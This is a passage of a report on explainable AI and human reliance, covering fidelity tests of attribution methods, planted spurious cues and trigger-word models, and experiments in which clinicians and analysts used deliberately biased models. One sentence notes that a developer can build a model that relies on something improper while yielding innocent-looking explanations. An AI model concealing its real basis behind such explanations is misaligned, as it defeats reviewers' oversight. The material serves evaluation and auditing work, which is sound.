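Borders and colleagues describe domain-aware models broadly, as models that use physical principles, constraints or other expert knowledge to improve accuracy or interpretability. This knowledge can be built in through simulated training data, the structure of the network or limits on its output. In one project, analysts tracking a moving radioactive source got realistic paths only when their model included roads and speed limits.

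Oak Ridge National Laboratory built physics into the structure of networks that monitor a building's electricity supply. Many electrical signals contain harmonics, which are multiples of a base frequency. A 60-hertz square wave, for example, also has components at 180 and 300 hertz. An ordinary fully connected network links every frequency to every unit in its first layer, so it has to learn which frequencies belong together. The Oak Ridge team linked each unit only to a base frequency and its harmonics, which reduced the number of adjustable values from 1 billion to 3 million.

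The researchers injected known waveforms into the power system of a laboratory building and trained three types of network to identify them.

| Network | Accuracy without harmonic layer | Accuracy with harmonic layer |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (fully connected) | 17% | 70% |
| ResNet | 20% | 81% |
| U-Net | 60% | 82% |

The remaining errors also made more sense. A network with the harmonic layer might get the base frequency of a square wave wrong but would usually still classify the wave as square.

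A reviewer can see which frequencies each unit in the first layer combines, but nobody can read the whole network, which has 3 million adjustable values. The method also depends on the physics suiting the task. Oak Ridge chose test waveforms with clear harmonics, so the results don't show how well the layer would work on equipment whose signals lack them.

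## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation can convince a reader without accurately describing the model. Suppose two tools draw heat maps for the classifier that treats snow as evidence of a bear. One map highlights the bear's fur and the other highlights the snow. Only the second is true of the model, though most people would find the first more sensible. An explanation is faithful, or has high fidelity, if it accurately describes the model, whether or not the model is good.

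Smith and colleagues warn that relying on people to judge fidelity favours persuasive explanations over accurate ones. Many developers defend their methods by showing that the explanations resemble the reasons a person would give, and the map of the fur would pass that test.

A faithful explanation can still mislead someone who reads it as a fact about the world. For example, one sensor might record radiation from a container plus the background, while a second records only the background. The second reading is unrelated to whether the container holds uranium, but a good model subtracts it from the first, so a faithful explanation will mark it as important. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods mark such inputs as important. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*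 (2026) therefore scores an explanation twice, once against the inputs that determine the right answer and once against the inputs the model uses. Comparing the two scores helps show whether a fault lies in the model or the explanation.

### The "curtains" spectrograms

In the Oak Ridge case mentioned earlier, the team looked for vertical stripes in heat maps to judge whether a network had learned the features experts expected during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a new task. Anderson and colleagues report that misleading stripes occasionally appeared before fine-tuning, when the network was predicting "curtains", a category in ImageNet, the photograph collection it had learned from.

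The heat maps may have been faithful, since the network probably did respond to the stripes, much as it would to the folds of a real curtain. The maps showed which parts of the image the network responded to, but not what it identified them as. The absurd label made the error obvious, but a fine-tuned network that can answer only "alarm" or "no alarm" would never produce such a label, so a similar error would be harder to notice.

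Anderson and colleagues' new method adds random noise inside the network as it processes a spectrogram. If a region's importance fluctuates a lot under the noise, the method assigns that region lower confidence. They report how well an ordinary network and the new one performed on noisy inputs.

| Noise level | Ordinary network | New method | Difference in points (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.38% | 87.50% | +3 |
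| 0.10 (printed as 0.01, probably in error) | 71.88% | 75.00% | +3 |
| 0.15 | 56.25% | 62.50% | +6 |
| 0.20 | 56.25% | 53.12% | −3 |
| 0.25 | 25.00% | 40.62% | +16 |
| 0.50 | 12.50% | 21.88% | +9 |
| 0.75 | 3.12% | 9.38% | +6 |
| 1.00 | 6.25% | 6.25% | none |

The new method did worse at a noise level of 0.20 and no better at 1.00. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/32, so the test may have used only 32 spectrograms. If so, the loss at 0.20 is one spectrogram and the largest gain, at 0.25, is five. The table covers only the network's predictions, so it is not evidence that the heat maps are faithful.

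### Tests against a known answer

Smith and colleagues measure the fidelity of an explanation for each input as

F = 1 − |φ − φ̂|

where φ is the input's true importance and φ̂ is the explanation's estimate, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If an input's true importance is 0.39 and a method reports 0.27, the fidelity is 0.88.

To know the true importance, they wrote two formulas themselves:

- y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + x₄
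- y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃x₄

The inputs have means of zero and standard deviations of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The team tested each formula with independent inputs and again with x₁ and x₂ perfectly correlated, which made four settings. In each setting they generated 1,000 cases, trained a random forest on them and applied the explanation methods to the forest. They calculated each input's true importance from the formula, as its Shapley share of the variance in y.

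LIME and two versions of SHAP were most accurate when the inputs were independent and did not interact. Correlation between inputs made them less accurate, and the interaction between x₃ and x₄ reduced their accuracy much further. The methods underestimated the influence of the interacting inputs and overestimated that of the others. LIME did worst, and the version of SHAP designed for correlated inputs did worse than ordinary SHAP once there was an interaction. Two measures based on the random forest itself stayed accurate, but they describe the whole model and cannot explain a single output. Smith and colleagues concluded that current methods suit only "very low risk applications".

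They also acknowledge that LIME and SHAP are designed to explain single cases, whereas the test averaged their results into global scores. This may have affected the results a good deal, because variance squares the size of each effect, while analysts usually average the absolute sizes of SHAP values. The table below shows what averaging absolute values would give if the inputs were independent, the forest had learned the formula perfectly, and SHAP were exactly right about every case.

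| Input | No interaction: true share | No interaction: averaged SHAP | Interaction: true share | Interaction: averaged SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6% | 13% | 2% | 11% |
| x₂ | 55% | 40% | 20% | 34% |
| x₃ | 14% | 20% | 39% | 27% |
| x₄ | 25% | 27% | 39% | 27% |

Averaging even perfect local explanations would give x₂ too little credit in the first formula and the interacting inputs too little in the second. Smith and colleagues report both errors, so some of the lost fidelity may come from the averaging.

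The test has two other weaknesses. The true values describe the formulas, but the methods were explaining a forest that may have learned the formulas imperfectly. The calculation for correlated inputs also leaves out a covariance term, so it gives 2x₁ + 3x₂ a variance of 40 instead of 64. The finding that interactions do more harm than correlation is therefore tentative.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoided the problem of imperfect learning by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand. Each network has one known behaviour, like a unit test in software engineering. All the methods did well on a simple weighted sum, but interactions between inputs caused errors, and which methods were affected depended on the kind of interaction. When one input changed the weight of another, Kernel SHAP had an average squared error of 0.128 and LIME 0.099, while integrated gradients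 had no error. When inputs could cancel each other out, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175, and a method that samples Shapley values did best with 0.055.

The tests also exposed a bug in Captum, a popular software library. Its version of the DeepLIFT method gave large scores to inputs that had no effect on the prediction. The average error fell from 62.9 to zero when Lee and colleagues applied the method as its inventors had recommended. An agency could therefore get a false explanation from a sound method if the software implements it incorrectly.

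### Comparing explanations with experts' reasons

Smith and colleagues also asked five cybersecurity experts, with 2 to 10 years of experience, to judge 20 PDF files from their metadata and list the signs that each file was malicious or harmless. The experts' verdicts were very consistent. The team compared the experts' most common reasons with the top features that two versions of SHAP identified for the 135-input malicious-PDF detector.

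Ordinary SHAP matched 20 percent of the experts' features, and the version for correlated inputs matched 8 percent. Only about 70 percent could have matched, because the rest, such as "normal looking metadata", were too abstract for the detector's inputs to represent. The ordinary version is called TreeSHAP in the main text but Kernel SHAP in an appendix, so it is unclear which one scored 20 percent.

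This comparison provides little evidence about fidelity, because the experts gave their own reasons for judging the files, not the detector's. A low match could mean that the explanations were wrong, or that they correctly described a detector that relies on different signs than the experts do. The comparison does suggest that analysts would find many of the explanations unfamiliar. The two versions of SHAP also shared less than 20 percent of their features, so an analyst's understanding of the detector would depend heavily on which version the software used.

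### Changing the model or planting a false cue

If an explanation describes a model, it should change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, in some cases one layer at a time, and comparing the heat maps before and after. For the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient explanation consists of the two weights, so it changes when they do.

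The maps from some image methods barely changed, including those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). The researchers also trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels, so that it could not learn what a zero looks like. Most methods still produced much the same map of a zero as they did for a network trained on correct labels. Only two methods fully passed both checks, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023).

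A method may fail the test partly because of the images chosen. A picture of a single digit on a blank background leaves little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image and trained separate networks to recognise one or the other. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test by highlighting the right object for each network. Passing is only a minimum requirement, though, because an explanation can react to a change in the model and still describe the model wrongly.

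A harder test is to plant a fault and see whether explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models that verifiably relied on artificial cues in images. They tested feature attributions, concept methods and rankings of the training examples that most influenced an output. None was effective at detecting a cue the user did not already know about, especially one like a blurred background. A heat map can highlight the background but cannot show that the model is relying on the blur. Attributions also falsely suggested that some models relied on a planted cue.

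These results matter to government reviewers because they usually don't know which fault to look for. LIME exposed the atheism classifier's reliance on "Posting" because anyone could see the word was irrelevant, but many false cues are less obvious.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that earlier evaluations had serious weaknesses and that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. They called for new techniques to detect such cues from the information in explanations. This leaves open whether a person looking at ordinary heat maps would notice anything wrong.

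### Removing the inputs marked as important

Testers can also remove some of the inputs and see how far the model's output falls. Sarpong and Commey describe two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall after removing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is the fall after removing all the other inputs, and a smaller fall is better.

The measures can give different results for which explanation is more faithful. For example, the earlier formula f = 2a + 3b + cd has an output of 11 when a = 1, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 3. One explanation lists c and d as the most important inputs, and another lists b and c.

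| Inputs picked out | Fall after setting them to zero | Fall after setting the others to zero |
|---|---|---|
| c and d | 6 | 5 |
| b and c | 9 | 8 |

Comprehensiveness favours b and c, while sufficiency favours c and d. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes such reversals as a practical problem for auditors. A supplier could report whichever measure made its explanations look better, so an agency should specify the measure before it sees the results.

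The result of a test also depends on what replaces a removed input. In images, testers may use noise or fill the gap with plausible pixels, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods is highly sensitive to this choice. Removal can also create out-of-distribution inputs, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that a fidelity test should use only the kinds of alteration the model was trained to handle. Hase and colleagues recommend training models on texts with hidden words, which would make them suitable for a test that hides words, but many models in use were not trained this way.

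Some newer methods search for the image regions that most affect the output. Testers often judge them by insertion, which adds regions back in order of importance and records how quickly the model's score rises. *PhaseWin* (2026) includes a test on images that a model had misclassified, where each method had to find evidence for the correct class. A slow, thorough search scored 0.48, and a faster approximation, PhaseWin, scored 0.43, more than twice RISE's score. But these methods look for regions that raise the model's score, which is also what insertion measures, so their high insertion scores are weaker evidence of fidelity than they appear.

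### Why attributions can fail to answer a question

Explanation methods often give different results, though how much they differ depends on the data. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), most of the methods tested on a table of personal incomes shared at least nine of their ten most important inputs. That dataset normally has 14 inputs, so any two lists of ten would share at least six. For the PDF detector, the minimum possible overlap between the two versions of SHAP was far lower.

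Even if the methods agreed, they would not suit every question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods can do no better than guessing at how the output would respond to a change in one input, such as whether a higher credit score would raise the chance of getting a loan.

For example, suppose two models each have one input, x, and both output 0 at the baseline (x = 0) and 1 in the actual case (x = 1). Both get an attribution of 1, the difference between the two outputs. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's climbs to 1.5 halfway and then falls back to 1. Increasing x slightly from 1 would therefore raise the first model's output and lower the second's, even though their attributions are the same.

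The attribution is still true, because moving from the baseline to the actual case raised the output by 1 in both models. But the user wanted to know what happens next, and the attribution doesn't show that.

The theorem covers any method that has the completeness property of integrated gradients and is also linear. Linear means that if a model simply adds together a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also makes three assumptions:

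- The baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. A black image or the whole training set usually meets this condition.
- The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones with sharp bends. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.
- The user wants a rule that works for every model in that range, including the worst case.

Under these conditions, a user's rule for reading the attributions always satisfies

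specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the user is testing whether a model relies on an X-ray's watermark, sensitivity is the share of models relying on the watermark that the rule flags, and specificity is the share of other models that it does not flag. A user who ignored the explanation and flagged 70 percent of models at random would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which is the best the theorem allows.

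The worst-case assumption is the most open to challenge, since real training may rarely produce the models that the proof relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image experiments only tested explanations of single pixels, and a reviewer would more often ask about a whole region.

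The theorem does not apply to some questions. If the model is linear, all the common methods describe it correctly. A gradient predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, the user can run the model many times on altered inputs and observe the output. In one example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5 percent could move the output by more than 1 percent. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90 percent of sensitive models without a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the user has to ask a narrow question.

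*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for much simpler functions. It shows that scores for individual inputs can fail when there is just one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups instead.

A developer can also deliberately build a model that relies on something improper but yields innocent-looking explanations.

### Where the methods stood in late 2026

Benchmarks with known answers have become more realistic, but no method does well on all of them. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) uses artificial data with parts that can be removed cleanly, such as the wings of a drawn bird. It defines a part's true importance as the change in the model's output when that part alone is altered. The table gives the average similarity between the explanations and the true importance,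 where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Black-and-white images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| T-SHAP, by region | – | 0.39 | – |
| T-SHAP, by window | – | 0.42 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

The near-perfect score for gradients comes from a table with only three inputs. On images, LIME had the lowest similarity but was the best at separating relevant from irrelevant areas, with a score of 0.93 where 0.5 is chance. LIME divides an image into regions before scoring them, so its scores separated the bird from the background, but they did not correctly identify which parts of the bird mattered.

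Some methods were at a disadvantage. Kernel SHAP used only 25 altered copies of each image, while LIME used 1,500. The definition of true importance also resembles occlusion, which gives c and d 6 each in the earlier formula. Exact Shapley values, which are 3 each, would therefore be penalized.

A test on language models by Lee and colleagues has a similar bias. They trained a small model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared, then measured how much of each explanation's weight fell on that word. Deleting one word at a time scored a perfect 1.00, sampled Shapley values 0.67, LIME 0.37, Kernel SHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04. The task favours deletion because a single word determines the response. On a version of the model that responded less reliably to the trigger, no method scored above 0.08.

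Evidence from inside language models is also discouraging. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. The correlation between the size of the score and the size of the effect was only 0.26 to 0.28, and the sign of the score did not reliably indicate the direction of the effect.

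A method can also succeed on one model and fail on another that gives the same answers. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects one chemical pattern in a molecule. The networks made no errors on millions of molecules, so any mistake in an explanation came from the explanation method. Integrated gradients did best, while GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two popular methods for this type of network, were mostly no better than chance. When the team changed only the final calculation, the networks still classified every molecule correctly, but integrated gradients gave perfect rankings for many more patterns.

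A good benchmark result therefore doesn't show that a method will work on an agency's own model. The suppressor-variable study recommends running simulations with realistic data from the relevant field. For example, to vet an explanation tool for the uranium detector, a team could train one copy of the network on recordings in which a caesium-137 source always accompanies the uranium, and another on recordings without that false cue. The team would first confirm by direct tests that only the first copy relies on caesium. It could then give explanations from both copies to reviewers who haven't been told about the cue, and count how often they find it and how often they raise a false alarm.

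## How explanations change people's decisions

Even an accurate explanation is of little use to an operator unless it improves their decisions. Supporters hope explanations will help people accept a model's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

Suppose a model that gives yes-or-no answers is right with probability p. If a user accepts a share a of its right answers and rejects a share r of its wrong ones, then

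user's accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a user who accepts 80 percent of its right answers and rejects half of its wrong ones is right in 77 percent of cases. If explanations led this user to accept every answer, that figure would rise to 90 percent, but the user would no longer catch any errors. Experiments therefore need to measure both how often users accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a benefit from explanations but tested only correct advice, so it could not measure over-reliance.

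### Sandia's spam experiment

Sandia's SAGE project ran three studies of how people use explanations. In the first, 200 people recruited online each judged 80 emails, half of them spam. They saw the sender, the subject line, whether there was a link, photo or attachment, and a model's classification. With most emails they also saw SHAP values for three or seven features, as a graph or a table. The model was right 50 percent of the time for one group and 88 percent for the other.

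The explanations did not change people's overall accuracy. People with the weaker model were right about 57 percent of the time whichever display they saw. People with the better model were right 72 to 74 percent of the time, less often than if they had accepted all of its verdicts.

Participants followed about three-quarters of the verdicts from either model and trusted the two almost equally, with average scores of 29.4 and 29.2 out of 40. They got no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn how good their model was, and evidently they couldn't tell from the explanations either.

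Explanations did seem to matter when the better model labelled a spam email as legitimate. People were most likely to catch this mistake when they saw no explanation, and did significantly worse with all but one of the four displays with explanations. The exception was one of the two that showed three features. This is the most harmful kind of error for a cyber team because it lets an attack through.

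The result needs replication. Each participant who used the better model saw only one missed spam email per display, and the researchers compared many combinations of display, model and error, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also created the errors by reversing correct verdicts without changing the explanations, so a missed spam email came with the model's reasons for calling it spam. Participants never saw the explanation of a genuine mistake.

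### Explanations in a live security team

The second SAGE study followed cybersecurity analysts at work. The researchers recorded 36 days with an existing explanation display and 43 days with a new one based on TreeSHAP. The classifiers raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and the analysts escalated 17 of them for investigation. They opened the explanation for two of the nine alerts escalated with the old display and two of the eight escalated with the new one.

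These samples are too small to establish much. The true opening rate with the new display could be anywhere from about 3 to 65 percent. Even if the display had doubled the earlier rate, there would have been a 23 percent chance of two or fewer openings in eight cases. Cases in which someone opened the explanation took an average of 85 minutes before the change and 724 after it, but each average covers only two cases, and one of the later cases stayed open for almost a day.

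Only one of the 11 analysts answered the survey. This analyst strongly agreed that the explanation made clear how the model worked, but strongly disagreed that it showed how accurate the model was. This single response illustrates how someone can feel they understand a model without knowing when to trust it.

The analysts had practical reasons to ignore the explanations. The new display was in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training session. They could also examine the suspicious file itself, and the model was only one of several detectors, which often contradicted each other. The SAGE team concluded that it had been wrong to assume that understanding the model's reasoning would help analysts sort alerts.

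An HIV clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* similarly said they would open an explanation if the model's risk rating differed from their own, but probably not if the two matched. A clinician who does this won't see the explanation when they make the same mistake as the model.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Regulators have suggested explanations as a safeguard against model errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes.

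Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a deliberately biased one for the other three. A random half of the clinicians also saw image explanations. The biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant evidence. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density for patients over 80.

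| Condition | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy that the clinicians lost with the biased models (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is possible, but even at the top of that range the clinicians would have been about 4 points less accurate than without AI.

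Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. The experiment took place online, and clinicians with more training in reading heat maps might have done better. Still, these were the people who would use such a model on a ward, and most of them were misled by a bad model even when they saw a faithful explanation of it.

### Evidence from larger sets of experiments

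*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

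How well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

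Whether an experiment included explanations made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than experiments that randomly assign explanations provide, because the comparison is mostly between experiments that also differed in task, participants and model.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, mainly because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

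The team also tried showing the AI's separate judgements of the car's photographs and its specifications. This display raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8 to 74.7 percent but reduced rejection of wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. The net gain of about 2 points was not statistically significant. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate model, the formula above implies that the display would make their decisions worse if the model were right less than about 55 percent of the time. A model that is reliable on familiar inputs could fall below that level on unfamiliar ones.

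Most of the change occurred when the two judgements agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct, but people treated it as confirmation. They rejected 25.0 percent of wrong advice when they could see the agreement and 37.5 percent when they couldn't. An agency that displays several explanations or model outputs side by side could create the same false reassurance.

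### Experiments in which explanations helped

The most favourable result comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers to inspect 200 images of circuit boards each. All the workers saw a model's quality score for each image, and a random group also saw a heat map of where the model detected possible defects. The heat maps raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on good and defective boards, from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. Workers took about five seconds per image with or without the heat maps.

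In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent. They found 90.4 percent of the lesions with or without the maps, so the gain came from fewer false alarms.

| Experiment | Right outputs accepted, without and with explanation | Wrong outputs rejected, without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|
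| Used-car prices, Mishra and colleagues | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Circuit boards, Senoner and colleagues | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Chest X-rays, Senoner and colleagues | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |

Only the factory workers became better at rejecting wrong outputs. A likely reason is that they could check the explanation against the product. If a map highlights one corner of a circuit board, an experienced worker can look there and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow may still not know whether it is a lesion.

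The figures for wrong outputs rest on few images. The model's published accuracy implies it was wrong about five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so different errors might have produced a different result.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, gave 76 dermatologists AI explanations based on the visual signs that dermatologists use. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 percent with AI but no explanations to 82.7 percent with explanations, a small effect (0.29 standard deviations). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. All of them had seen the same images earlier with AI but no explanations, so practice could account for a little of the gain.

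The earlier study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses. According to Chanda and colleagues, the gain in accuracy was not significant. An agency that asked only whether its staff liked the explanations would have judged them a clear success without learning whether they improved accuracy.

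In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to different kinds of help from GPT-4, an older language model, on 20 cases each. Those who saw the model explain its diagnosis step by step in prose were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

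Part of this gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 percent when it didn't. An analysis that adjusted for this difference still showed a benefit from the reasoning, but the benefit was not significant in the cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong. The reasoning also did not clearly help radiologists catch errors. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30 percent of the time with it and 25 to 31 percent without it.

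Evidence from other medical studies is mixed. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, lay people reading radiology reports made more accurate decisions when they were given explanations. In a trial with 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with AI. With heat maps added, it was 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts that trial among the eight studies with a low risk of bias, 15.7 percent of those it reviewed.

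### Remedies for over-reliance

People can rely too much on a system for ordinary reasons, such as time pressure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also links over-reliance to explanations that users find highly reassuring. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies into those that help users understand how reliable the system is, which include explanations, and those that make users consider the evidence for themselves.

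A common remedy for over-reliance is cognitive forcing, which requires users to think more before accepting a model's advice. For example, software might hide the model's answer until the user has entered their own. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but required more effort from users. A team with a long queue of alerts may be unable to make that effort on every case.

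Wrong advice can still mislead people who decide before seeing it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists gave their own answers before they saw any advice. Correct advice then raised their accuracy by 3 points, while wrong advice lowered it by 7. Their accuracy might have fallen even further if they had seen the wrong advice first.

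In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing its explanation. They were right 37.0 percent of the time alone, 49.8 percent after the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence rose over the three steps, although the explanation did not improve their accuracy. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants.

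Another proposal, evaluative AI, presents evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the conclusion to the user. A cyber analyst might see the signs that a file is malicious beside the signs that it is harmless. This avoids giving people a recommendation to defer to, but it takes longer to read, and the evidence still has to be accurate.

Listing alternatives may not be enough to keep people from accepting a wrong answer. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, one group of radiologists saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they still gave it as their answer 63 to 80 percent of the time, far more often than radiologists who saw a single diagnosis. But the experiment was not a full test of evaluative AI, because the list was in order of likelihood and so showed which answer the AI ranked first.

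Smaller changes to the display have also had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises research in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies. Another experiment with 400 people tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes a more promising result from highlighting only the explanations that fit the user's own reasoning.

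### Who benefits, and for which task

Expertise alone does not predict who will benefit from explanations. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task online with untrained people, heat maps helped them by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. Chanda and colleagues found no link between dermatologists' experience and how much explanations helped them. Training helped only somewhat in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), where trained tutors went wrong in 66 percent of cases in which the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5 percent for online workers. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the more experienced clinicians followed the AI more often, though the study had only ten participants.

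The task seems to matter more. Operators benefit most when an explanation directs them to something they can quickly check themselves, as in the circuit-board inspection. A list of feature weights gives them much less to check. Mishra and colleagues similarly distinguish information about how a system reached its answer from evidence about the case itself.

People who build and maintain models have a different use for explanations. In the third SAGE study, researchers interviewed three people who maintained Sandia's malware classifiers or supported that work. Their job was to find wrong predictions, decide whether the files were really malicious, and choose new training examples. Unlike the analysts, they had reason to ask why the model had failed, and could spend hours finding out. They thought explanations could help them find similar files, study errors and decide which features to add.

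All three also wanted the display to show how certain the model was. They found some feature names obscure. For example, a high score for "pdf_text_keyword_here" did not show whether the word "here" appeared often in the file or hardly at all. They wanted a link to the part of the file that had produced the score, which analysts could then have checked.

These interviews are a reason to try explanations with maintainers first, but they do not prove a benefit. Three people described how they might use a tool, and nobody measured whether the tool helped them find more faults. It might not, since explanations in the study that trained models on planted image cues were ineffective at revealing a cue the user didn't already suspect.

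An agency that wants to give its operators explanations can test their effect on its own task, provided the test includes enough wrong outputs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 percent in the share of wrong outputs that operators reject, it would need nearly 400 wrong outputs judged with explanations and as many without, even if every judgement were independent. If the model errs 5 percent of the time, finding that many would take almost 8,000 ordinary cases in each group. The agency would do better to plant errors, as Jabbour and colleagues did, in a trial where the errors can do no harm.

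## How out-of-distribution detectors score an input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector requires less of operators than an explanation does. It calculates a novelty score for each input and raises a warning when the score passes a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in what they calculate the score from, which determines what an agency needs from the model's supplier.

| Type of detector | What the score measures | What the agency needs |
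|---|---|---|
| Output score | How strongly the model favours a known class | The model's output numbers |
| Distance score | How far the input is from the training examples | The training examples and usually the model's internal features |
| Density score | How common similar inputs were in training | The same, and a fitted density |
| Training with outliers | How the retrained model scores the input | The right to retrain the model, and example outliers |
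| Vision-language score | Whether an image fits the task's class names better than other words | A separate pretrained model and a list of words |

### Scores from the model's output

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ)

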